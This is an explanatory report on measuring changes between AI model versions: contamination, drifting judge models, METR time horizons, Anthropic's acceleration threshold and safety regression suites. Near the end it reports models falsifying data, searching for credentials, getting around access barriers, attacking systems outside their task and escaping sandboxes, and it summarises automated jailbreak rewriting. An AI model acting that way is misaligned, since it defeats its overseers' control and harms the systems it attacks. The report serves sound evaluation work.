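Contamination occurs when a model's training data include a test's questions or answers. The model can then do well from memory, and its score overstates how well it would do on new problems. Contamination tends to favour newer versions, because people publish and discuss solutions online after a test comes out, and a later version's training data are more likely to include this material.

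In the example above, suppose that the answers to 40 of the 500 questions appeared online after the old version's training data ended. The old version gets 28 of them right, and the new version gets all 40 right because it has memorised the answers. This adds 12 correct answers, which account for 2.4 of the 3 points. On the other 460 questions, the old version gets 322 right and the new version gets 325, a gain of less than 1 point.

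The error from leaked questions always points in the same direction, so neither pairing nor a larger sample corrects it. Testers can compare the gain on questions that may have leaked with the gain on those that have not. They can also reword the questions and see whether the new version's score falls more than the old one's. If two versions share a pre-trained base, both were trained on the same leaked answers in pre-training, but further training could still add others.

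Questions written after both versions' training cutoffs are a stronger check but expensive. With 100 of them, the paired standard error in the example would be 3.3 points, too large to confirm or rule out a gain of 3. NAAIMES recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce the risk that they end up in training data. The US standards institute NIST does this in its AI Technology Evaluation programme. According to Defense One (2026), the programme gives models blind test data that are not meant for training, starting with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

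An agent with internet access can also look up answers during the test. If testers ran the old version in January and the new one in June, the new version may find solutions that did not exist in January. Testers can reduce this advantage by blocking the relevant sites or running both versions in the same week.

### When the judge is a model that changes

Language models often grade answers that have no single correct wording, and developers update these grading models too. An update can make a test stricter or more lenient even if its questions and grading instructions stay the same.

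Updating a judge model doesn't always make it more accurate. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) compares successive models' grades of how relevant passages are to search queries with people's grades. When GPT-5 mini replaced GPT-4o mini, exact agreement with people on one dataset fell from 56% to 36% with one set of instructions but rose from 39% to 45% with another. An update can also introduce new mistakes even if it improves overall agreement. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite agreed with people more often than version 3.1 did, but got wrong 5.7% of the cases that the older version had got right. These figures may not carry over to grading safety, but they are a good reason to check a judge again after every update.

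The choice of judge can greatly affect the results of safety tests. Messing had three judges grade four models' responses to 36 demonstration prompts from AILuminate. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 44% of the variance in the average result, and disagreements about particular responses for another 17%. Collecting more questions does not reduce this kind of error, as *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out, but averaging over several judges does. In Messing's projections, using three judges and three wordings of the grading prompt roughly halved the standard error, at nine times the cost.

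AILuminate version 1.0 used a panel of judges, but since version 1.2 MLCommons has used a single evaluator that it trained. Older and newer results may therefore differ even if the chatbot behaves identically.

If testers keep the old version's answers, they can regrade them with the new judge to separate a change in the model from a change in the judge. Suppose the old judge passed 70% of the old version's answers, and the new judge passes 64% of those same answers and 68% of the new version's. The new version has gained 4 points. Comparing 68% with the original 70% would show a 2-point loss instead, because the new judge is stricter. Regrading saved answers is also much cheaper than running the old version again.

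Using one judge for both versions removes its bias from the comparison only if the bias is the same for both. Suppose each version is right 70% of the time, but the new one writes more convincing wrong answers. If the judge accepts every right answer, 5% of the old version's wrong answers and 15% of the new one's, the scores will be 71.5% and 74.5%, an apparent gain of 3 points that comes entirely from the judge's errors.

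To detect this, people need to grade a sample of answers from both versions. NAAIMES recommends checking automated grades against human ones on a representative sample, and testers can use the disagreements to correct the scores. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) warns that such a correction has the same statistical problems as the small sample it is based on. If people disagree with the automated judge on 5 of 100 answers, all in the same direction, the correction is 5 points with a standard error of about 2.2. A sample of 100 answers from each version would therefore be too small to establish a gain of 3 points.

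## Following capability over many versions

A fair comparison of two versions shows whether the newer one is better, but testers need to measure many versions on one scale to find out whether capability is rising steadily, speeding up or levelling off. Few tests stay useful long enough for this. METR released an enlarged set of tasks in January 2026, and its progress report for February already described the set as "nearly saturated" (METR, 2026).

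METR rates tasks by how long people take to complete them, so it can extend the scale by adding longer tasks. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, estimates the difficulty of many benchmarks from models' scores on them and combines the benchmarks into one index.

### METR's time horizon

METR researchers including Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) introduced the time horizon because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant in practice. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model can work alone. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

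The current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take people about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays professionals, who average about five years' experience, to do most of the tasks. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours. For tasks without reliable human times, it relies mainly on estimates. The professionals start without knowing the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours, while a colleague who knew the code might need much less time.

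Each model attempts each task several times, and METR marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. It then fits a logistic curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The formula simplifies to p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β). If a task is as long as the horizon, t/h is 1 and p is 50%. Because the curve uses the logarithm of task length, going from one hour to two is the same step as going from ten hours to twenty.

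METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. It groups similar tasks into families and weights each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

The same curve gives the 80% horizon, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the 80% horizon is 3 hours if β is 1, but about 1.2 hours if β is 0.6. Two versions with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ greatly in how reliably they do shorter tasks.

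The 50% in a 50% horizon is also an average across tasks, so a model may succeed far more often on some tasks of that length than on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### How fast the horizon doubles

In the table that METR (2026) published with the enlarged suite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, has a horizon of 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released 273 days later in November 2025, has a horizon of 320 minutes. The horizon grew by a factor of 320 / 60 ≈ 5.33, or log₂ 5.33 ≈ 2.415 doublings, so the doubling time is 273 / 2.415 ≈ 113 days.

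Two models are a weak basis for a trend. The 95% confidence intervals for their horizons are 32 to 106 minutes for the older model and 170 to 729 minutes for the newer one. The doubling time is about 400 days if calculated from the closest ends of these intervals and about 60 days if calculated from the furthest ends. This range exaggerates the uncertainty, since both models did the same tasks and some of the error probably affects both horizons in the same direction.

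A line fitted to many models is more stable, but METR's own fits still differ by more than a factor of two.

| Models included | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, using old values for the three earliest models |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The measured growth rate depends on the period, because growth seems to have sped up and including earlier years lowers the average. It also depends on the tasks. On the old suite, the horizon rose from 5.4 minutes for the first GPT-4 to 138 minutes for GPT-5, or one doubling every 188 days. On the enlarged suite, the horizon for the same two models rose from 3.5 to 214 minutes, or one doubling every 148 days. The two columns also cover different sets of models, because METR re-estimated only 14 of the original 33.

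Whether a new version departs from the trend depends on which of these lines testers extend. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 73 days after Opus 4.5. From a starting horizon of 320 minutes, a doubling time of 89 days predicts a horizon of about 9 hours for Opus 4.6, and a doubling time of 196 days predicts about 7. METR measured 12 hours, above both predictions. But Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours, so the result is compatible with either trend and with a much sharper rise. One of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), thinks many people overstate the precision of these measurements.

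### Why METR distrusts horizons above 16 hours

METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it solves to locate the model's horizon. Only 31 tasks in the suite take people eight hours or more, and none takes more than 30 hours. METR has times from successful human attempts at just 5 of the 31 and uses estimates for the others. METR (2026) calculates that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates are also the most likely to be too high, which would raise the measured horizons of the best models.

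With so few failures on the longest tasks, results on shorter tasks have a surprisingly large effect on the estimated horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very short tasks. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. Failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve slope more gently, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. The same change almost doubled the 80% horizon, to more than two hours.

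A handful of tasks can matter just as much. Opus 4.6's horizon falls to 7 hours and 11 minutes without the roughly 15% of tasks that are public. Most of the difference comes from a few public machine-learning tasks where Opus 4.6 did much better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on these tasks, and METR thinks the scores are genuine, since Opus 4.6 is good at this kind of optimisation.

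As of 2 September 2026, the last model METR had added to its public chart was an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, on 8 May. It added its warning about values above 16 hours the same day. METR later tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol and got results from 11 to over 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. METR's *Featured Research* lists an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 dated 22 September, but when METR studied the pace of progress at Anthropic that autumn, it reported the change in pace using an index of benchmark scores.

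METR has also tried a measure that doesn't run out of tasks. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. Below it, the agent is cheaper. In the first trial, six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, which volunteers had already cut from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each further 1% improvement. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. A better model can always find a larger improvement, at least until the training can hardly get any faster, but the trial covered only one project and the human cost is very uncertain.

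Another objection is that the tasks are too tidy. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons are much shorter on real work, citing data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. METR accepts part of this. It has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and when it judges their work as a whole instead of using automatic checks. A constant gap between tests and real work would leave the doubling time unchanged, so Naam's claim that the gap is growing matters more to anyone following the trend.

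### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Timing people is slow and expensive, and many benchmarks have no human times at all. The Epoch Capabilities Index needs none. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which estimates the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty is expected to score 50%. The curve has the same shape as METR's, but difficulty is estimated from the pattern of scores instead of from how long the tasks take people, and the slope varies by benchmark instead of by model.

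Two models with no benchmark in common, such as the oldest and newest in this invented example, are linked through other models that share benchmarks with each of them.

| Model | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 50% | Not tested |
| Middle | 88% | 27% |
| Newest | Not tested | 73% |

Suppose α is 1 for both benchmarks and the difficulty of benchmark 1 is 0. The oldest model scores 50% on benchmark 1, so its capability is 0, and the middle model scores 88%, so its capability is 2. The middle model scores only 27% on benchmark 2, so that benchmark's difficulty must be about one unit above the model's capability, at 3. The newest model scores 73% on benchmark 2, so its capability is one unit above that difficulty, at 4. The formula also predicts the scores missing from the table, which are about 98% for the newest model on benchmark 1 and about 5% for the oldest on benchmark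 2.

The real calculation finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit all the scores. The scores don't determine the scale, because adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves every predicted score unchanged, as does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Epoch therefore sets the zero point and the size of a unit by convention, and a gain of five points is meaningful only in comparison with other gains on the same index.

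The links between benchmarks are weakest when a test is nearly saturated. With α at 1, raising a score from 50% to 52% adds 0.08 to the estimated capability, but raising it from 96% to 98% adds 0.71, about nine times as much. A few mislabelled questions could cause the second change. The links stay strong if evaluators replace a benchmark before scores get that high and test several models on both the old benchmark and the new one.

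An error in one link also affects models further along. Suppose the middle model had memorised some answers to benchmark 1 and would otherwise have scored 73%. With that score, its estimated capability would be 1 instead of 2, the estimated difficulty of benchmark 2 would be 2 instead of 3, and the newest model's estimated capability would be 3 instead of 4, even though the newest model never took benchmark 1.

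A single number also hides differences between kinds of capability. If a new version gets better at programming and worse at biology, its index score may stay the same. The index is useful for following the general pace of progress, but a developer assessing a particular danger still needs the separate scores.

### Replacing a test without breaking the series

When a test is saturated or turns out to be faulty, testers can run it and its replacement on the same models and use the results to connect the two scales. The models should cover a wide range of ability, because the new test may not shift all scores by the same proportion.

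METR enlarged its task suite by adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and updating 53, often because the old task was confusing or easy to cheat on. This raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. At the same time, METR moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. It then ran some models in both programs to separate the effects of the two changes. On the new tasks, OpenAI's o3 had a similar horizon in both programs, 116 minutes in Vivaria and 119 in Inspect. On the old tasks, however, o3 and GPT-4o scored significantly higher in Vivaria.

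| Model | Horizon on old suite | Horizon on enlarged suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

No single conversion factor fits all these models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 122 minutes on the old suite, and METR's new table has no value for it. Converting it with GPT-5's ratio would give 189 minutes, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio would give 131. Using the geometric mean of the ratios for several models of similar ability is safer. METR re-estimated the horizons directly where it could. It left out models that were no longer available, needed substantial changes to the harness or were far from the best of their time. For the three earliest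 models in its trend, it kept the old values and labelled the result as a combined series.

This is another reason for a developer to keep its old models in working order. Once a company withdraws a model, nobody outside the company can run it on a new test.

The analysis can also change while the tasks stay the same. Until 3 March 2026, METR's calculation included a penalty on steep curves that it had not intended to apply in this form. The penalty made every curve too gentle, which raised the 50% horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones. Removing it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. METR had the results of every attempt, so it could recalculate the horizons without running the models again. The January table predates the correction. If the correction lowered Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 20% and left Claude 3.7 Sonnet's unchanged, the doubling time would rise from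 113 days to 130. Comparing one version's January value with another's April value could therefore create or hide part of a trend.

When a benchmark's questions are corrected, older versions of a model need new scores on the corrected set before anyone compares them with later versions. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected errors affecting 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, its benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) has 43 problems in the hardest tier, down from 50. If a model had solved 20 of the original 50 and failed all seven of the missing problems, its score would rise from 40% to 46.5% without any improvement in the model.

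Some benchmarks are not worth repairing. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix 500 real problems in software projects. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports an OpenAI audit from February 2026. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark) had tests that rejected correct solutions. If those tests accepted no correct solution at all, a model could score at most 84% without cheating. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Scores from before these flaws became serious can still help to link older models, but adding new versions' scores would carry the errors forward.

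### Has progress doubled?

A developer can use the past trend in capability as a baseline, testing whether capability is now rising faster than that trend rather than how capable a single version is. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses such a test for AI research and development, because models that speed up the creation of their successors could bring other dangers sooner than expected.

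Under version 3.1, Anthropic considers a model to have reached this threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. A "dramatic acceleration" of progress also counts. This means that Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant contributions from AI, and that automated research, rather than more staff or computing power, plausibly caused much of the difference.

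Effective compute grows by a multiple each year, so in Anthropic's example, doubling the pace of progress turns a ninefold yearly increase into an 81-fold one. On an index like Epoch's, where a steady pace adds about the same number of points each year, doubling the pace adds twice as many points.

Doubled progress is also different from doubled productivity. Version 3.0 did not specify which it meant, but Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it meant the pace at which capabilities improve. Researchers who work twice as fast may still wait for the same experiments to finish on the same computers. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive, while measured progress had only about doubled. METR treated the polls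 as very weak evidence, as it had an earlier survey. In its review of Anthropic's February Risk Report, METR (2026) criticised that survey's sample size and framing, and said the report overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before it was fully automated.

Measurements in recent reports use Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. The calculation divides the rate at which scores have risen since a chosen date by the rate before that date. For example, if the index rose by 15 points a year before the date and 28.5 points a year after it, the ratio would be 1.9.

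| Source | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | At least 1.5x |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7x |
| METR's assessment, November 2026 | 1.9x, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5x to 2.8x |

The Opus card's figure is from thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and the Haiku card's is from Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's ratio is higher than the Haiku card's because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Thezvi notes that with public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. The unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend.

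METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment, with access to internal data and staff. Taking other evidence into account, it concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025 (plausible range 1.3x to 3x). It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and estimated, with much uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

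Sources disagree on whether this meets Anthropic's threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra interprets METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed it. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's earlier *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

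### The rate that nobody can observe

The main difficulty is that Anthropic cannot observe how fast it would have progressed without AI. METR's figures show how much this matters. Suppose AI caused 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 times the old rate. Other causes would then have raised the rate to about 1.18. Progress would be about 1.6 times as fast as without AI (1.9 / 1.18), which is clearly short of double. With the upper end of METR's interval, 2.8, the same calculation gives just over 2.

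Anthropic has since changed the comparison. According to Cotra, the baseline in the version that took effect in July 2026 is the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much to research. Anthropic can measure this rate because it is in the past, and by this standard the estimate is 1.9 if the chosen period was the fastest. The new baseline also stays fixed. If Anthropic compared each year with the one before, the rate of progress could grow by a factor of 1.6 every year without ever counting as doubled.

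The measured acceleration depends on the baseline period. METR warns that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. In the invented example, a baseline of 18 points a year instead of 15 would lower the ratio from 1.9 to about 1.6. Choosing the dividing date after seeing the scores can also exaggerate a change, because evaluators can easily pick the date that makes the two rates look most different. Anthropic's index may also overstate progress because it covers tasks that are easy to check.

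Faster progress in capability doesn't by itself show that AI caused the speedup. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted results it had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new method like this can speed up progress even if people do all the research.

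Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the company's research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him promising a report on where Anthropic stands against its policy. Outsiders cannot yet check the answer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster. Anthropic could still publish the ratio for several baseline periods, with and without unreleased models. This would show readers how much the result depends on those choices while revealing little to competitors about how Anthropic trains its models.

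## Finding losses of safe behaviour between versions

A new version can be better overall and still lose capabilities or safe behaviours that its predecessor had. Total scores can easily hide these regressions, so testers need to compare the two versions case by case.

### Building a regression suite

A regression suite is a set of test cases that testers run on every version. Many of the cases come from past failures. When a model gives dangerous advice or complies with a jailbreak, the developer saves the conversation and checks whether later versions make the same mistake. OpenAI did this for GPT-6 Astra with jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing.

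The saved test cases have to stay the same from one model version to the next. *Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) describes a tool that stores its test cases with a digital fingerprint, which reveals any later change.

A regression suite built from the old version's failures favours the new version. Suppose two versions are equally safe, and each has an independent 10% chance of failing any of 1,000 cases. The old version fails about 100, which become the suite. The new version fails only about 10 of those, so it appears to have fixed 90% of the problems, even though it also fails about 90 of the 900 cases left out. Training a model on the suite can also raise its score without making it safer on other cases.

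Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, recommend testing each update on fresh cases as well as a permanent set. OpenAI partly follows this approach. Its fixed jailbreak test for Astra consists of prompts that attacker models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models, so the company expected the earlier GPT models to do worse on it. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, which helps show whether Astra's resistance extends to unfamiliar attacks.

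Companies that build products on someone else's model can keep their own test suites. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, suggest grouping the cases by risk and setting a separate limit for each group. A programming assistant might have to pass 95% of its database tests, produce valid formatting every time and never introduce a known security flaw. In a trial with 25 prompts, a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. Chishti and colleagues suspect an unannounced change by the provider, but they ran each prompt only three to five times, so ordinary variation could also explain the difference.

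### Counting changes in both directions

In this invented example, two versions each refuse 900 of the same 1,000 harmful requests.

| | New version refuses | New version answers |
|---|---|---|
| Old version refuses | 840 | 60 |
| Old version answers | 60 | 40 |

The average has not changed, but the new version answers 60 requests that the old one refused. The regression rate is the share of cases that went from right to wrong. Here it is 6% of all cases, or 6.7% of the 900 that the old version handled safely. Reports should state which denominator they use. Abbas and colleagues also propose measuring the share of outcomes that changed in either direction, which is 12% in this example.

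If a new version answers 60 requests about suicide that the old version refused, and refuses 60 about software piracy that the old version answered, its score is unchanged but it is probably more dangerous. Testers therefore need to read the cases that changed. They also need to run the old version twice, because some answers change by chance. If 40 refusals turn into answers between two runs of the old version, only about 20 of the 60 lost refusals are likely to be due to the update.

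A higher average can also hide losses. Hossain and colleagues tested small text classifiers by adding extra spaces to sentences, which should not affect the result. After retraining, accuracy on one set of original sentences rose from 46% to 73%. However, both versions classified 7,513 examples correctly without the extra spaces, and when the spaces were added, the old version kept its answer on 69% of these examples and the new version on only 45%.

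### Regressions in six model families

In their study of models that grade search results, Yu and colleagues also counted regressions, which were cases where the older version of a model matched the human grade exactly and the newer one did not. They did this for six families of models (Gemini Flash, Gemini Flash Lite, GPT Mini, GPT Nano, Qwen and Llama) and gave every version the same instructions.

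The table shows four updates under instructions to give a grade directly. The accuracy figures are simple averages across the study's two datasets, so the last column is approximate.

| Update | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Regressions, of all cases | Regressions, of cases the older version got right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash | 48% | 49% | 2.3% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5 Flash Lite | 53% | 58% | 5.7% | 11% |
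| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 23% | 38% | 6.7% | 29% |
| GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini | 58% | 37% | 28.0% | 48% |

Yu and colleagues describe their rates as shares of the older version's correct grades, but the totals fit only if they are shares of all cases. The older version, GPT-4o mini, was right 58% of the time. Losing 28% of those correct grades would lower accuracy by about 16 points, but it fell by 21.

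Llama 3.1 is the clearest example of a loss hidden by an overall gain. Its accuracy was 15 points higher than Llama 3's, but it failed more than a quarter of the items that Llama 3 had got right.

The regression rate also depends on the instructions. When the models first had to check each passage against a list of questions, the rate for the update from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini fell from 28.0% to 11.5%, while the rate for the update from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash rose from 4.8% to 11.5%. A developer should therefore test an update with the instructions its product uses.

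To check for random variation, the team ran the Gemini Flash models three times and found that overall accuracy barely changed. Stable overall accuracy can hide changes in individual answers, so the regression rate between two runs of the same version would have been a better check. The study tested relevance grading, so its rates may not apply to refusals.

### Attacking four generations of Gemma

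In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) used the same automated process to attack four generations of Google's open Gemma models. The process starts with 400 harmful requests from a public collection. It repeatedly rewrites them, for example as role play or in code, and keeps the most successful attack for each combination of strategy, encoding and type of harm. Mitra ran it three times against each model. An attack counted as successful if a small language model judged the response harmful and not a refusal.

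| Successful attacks | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original requests, without rewriting | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |
| Attacks developed against that model | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| Of these, cybercrime | 70.4% | 47.2% | 83.3% | 1.9% |
| Of these, misinformation | 7.4% | 16.7% | 79.6% | 52.8% |

Gemma 3 was easier to attack than the generations before and after it. Gemma 4 had the lowest overall attack success rate, but attacks that asked for misinformation still succeeded about half the time.

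Mitra also replayed the attacks developed against each model on the other three. Only 4.5% to 6.7% of the attacks developed against other generations worked on Gemma 3, compared with 33.7% of those developed against Gemma 3 itself. A regression suite made only of old attacks would have missed most of Gemma 3's vulnerability.

The evidence that Gemma 3 regressed is suggestive but not conclusive. Gemma 3 did worse in every run than Gemma 2 or Gemma 4 did in any run, but with three runs per model, even complete separation gives a p-value of 0.10. The models also range from 7 to 31 billion parameters, so they differ in more than their safety training. When a larger model checked 46 responses that the judge had labelled harmful, it agreed on only 34. The paper's first version counted every non-refusal as a success, which made the success rates two to three times as high.

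### How many trials a rare failure needs

The failures in both studies are common enough to count in a modest test. Many serious failures are much rarer, and a doubling of their rate is hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two failure rates, p₁ and p₂, at the 5% significance level, testers need approximately this many trials per version:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

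The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. For rates of 0.1% and 0.2%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.002995 / 0.000001, or about 23,500 trials per version. The testers would expect about 24 failures from one version and 47 from the other.

| Failure rates | Trials per version |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | About 200 |
| 1% and 2% | About 2,300 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | About 23,500 |
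| 0.01% and 0.02% | About 235,000 |

A model that passes every trial in a test may still fail occasionally. A model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure (0.99³⁰⁰). Zero failures in 300 trials therefore shows only that the failure rate is probably below about 1%. Showing that it is probably below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

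OpenAI reports that in one of Apollo Research's tests, a simulated research task, GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification.

OpenAI's simulation of internal programming work was large enough to compare rare failures. Across 54,218 tasks, a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. If the flags are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction from Sol to Astra is about 30% to 69%, so an improvement is likely but its size is uncertain. Searches for credentials such as passwords became more common despite the overall improvement.

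### How system cards compare a version with its predecessor

Developers need fewer trials if they choose difficult cases, because models fail on them more often. When its older safety tests became saturated, OpenAI introduced the Production Benchmarks, a set of conversations based on examples from real use. The set focuses on situations that existing models handled badly, so failure rates are much higher than in ordinary use.

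On these benchmarks, GPT-5.1 Thinking averaged 88.3% across 13 categories, almost the same as GPT-5 Thinking's 88.5%. But its score fell in ten categories and rose in only two.

| Safe responses | GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5.1 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 81.5% | 74.7% |
| Hate | 88.3% | 83.9% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 95.3% | 90.1% |
| Emotional reliance | 81.2% | 78.5% |
| Mental health | 46.6% | 68.4% |

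The large gain in mental health offset most of the losses. OpenAI described overall performance as comparable, but acknowledged "light regressions" in harassment, hate and sexual content. For sexual content involving minors, the rate of unsafe responses rose from 4.7% to 9.9%. OpenAI did not publish the number of conversations in each category, so readers cannot tell which differences could be due to chance. An increase of that size would be statistically significant with about 200 conversations per version.

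OpenAI also measured responses during A/B tests, in which some users get the new version and others the old one. For emotional reliance, GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse on the benchmark but better with real users, and OpenAI had high statistical confidence in the second result. Both results can be right because the benchmark consists of unusually hard conversations, many of them long and already containing bad responses from earlier models. Most of the other A/B results were inconclusive because the failures were rare and the tests small.

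OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compared the 15 August and 3 October versions of ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on the later version. It also created new tests for mental health and emotional reliance and ran them on both versions, although the earlier one predated the tests. Safe responses rose from 27.3% to 92.6% in mental health and from 50.7% to 97.6% in emotional reliance. Of 13 categories, only extremism had a lower score, by less than one point. The later version also made slightly more factual errors.

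OpenAI had warned that the new tests could change. In the GPT-5.1 card, the August version's score for emotional reliance is 68.8%, 18 points higher than in the addendum. Comparing the addendum's August score with a later version's score from the GPT-5.1 card would therefore exaggerate the improvement. Comparing scores within one card, where possible, avoids this error.

OpenAI ran several new tests on both Astra and Sol. In one, a model meets a barrier, such as a message denying access, and should not try to get around it. Sol tried in 64% of cases and Astra in 19%. In another, Sol attacked a system outside its assigned task in 55.4% of cases, while Astra never did. OpenAI wrote both tests after Sol's release, the second in response to Sol's role in the attack on Hugging Face. They are therefore useful for checking whether known problems persist, but less likely to reveal new ones.

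Anthropic compared how often Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 broke out of a weak sandbox. The rate fell with each version, so the latest result is not just a recovery from an unusually bad Mythos 5.1.

### Results with and without safeguards

A change in safeguards can hide a regression in the model itself. Suppose an old version answers 5% of harmful requests and a filter stops 90% of those answers, so 0.5% reach the user. The new version answers 10%, but a better filter stops 95%, which again leaves 0.5%. A test of the product shows no change, but an attacker who bypasses the filter will now succeed twice as often.

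Tests without safeguards can also give the wrong impression of what users experience. OpenAI measured how often several models caused harm in simulated workplaces, such as by leaking data or making unauthorised purchases. It ran the test with and without a policy on when the model should ask for the user's approval.

| Tasks with a harmful outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Without the approval policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
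| With the policy, as users get it | 8.0% | 3.0% |

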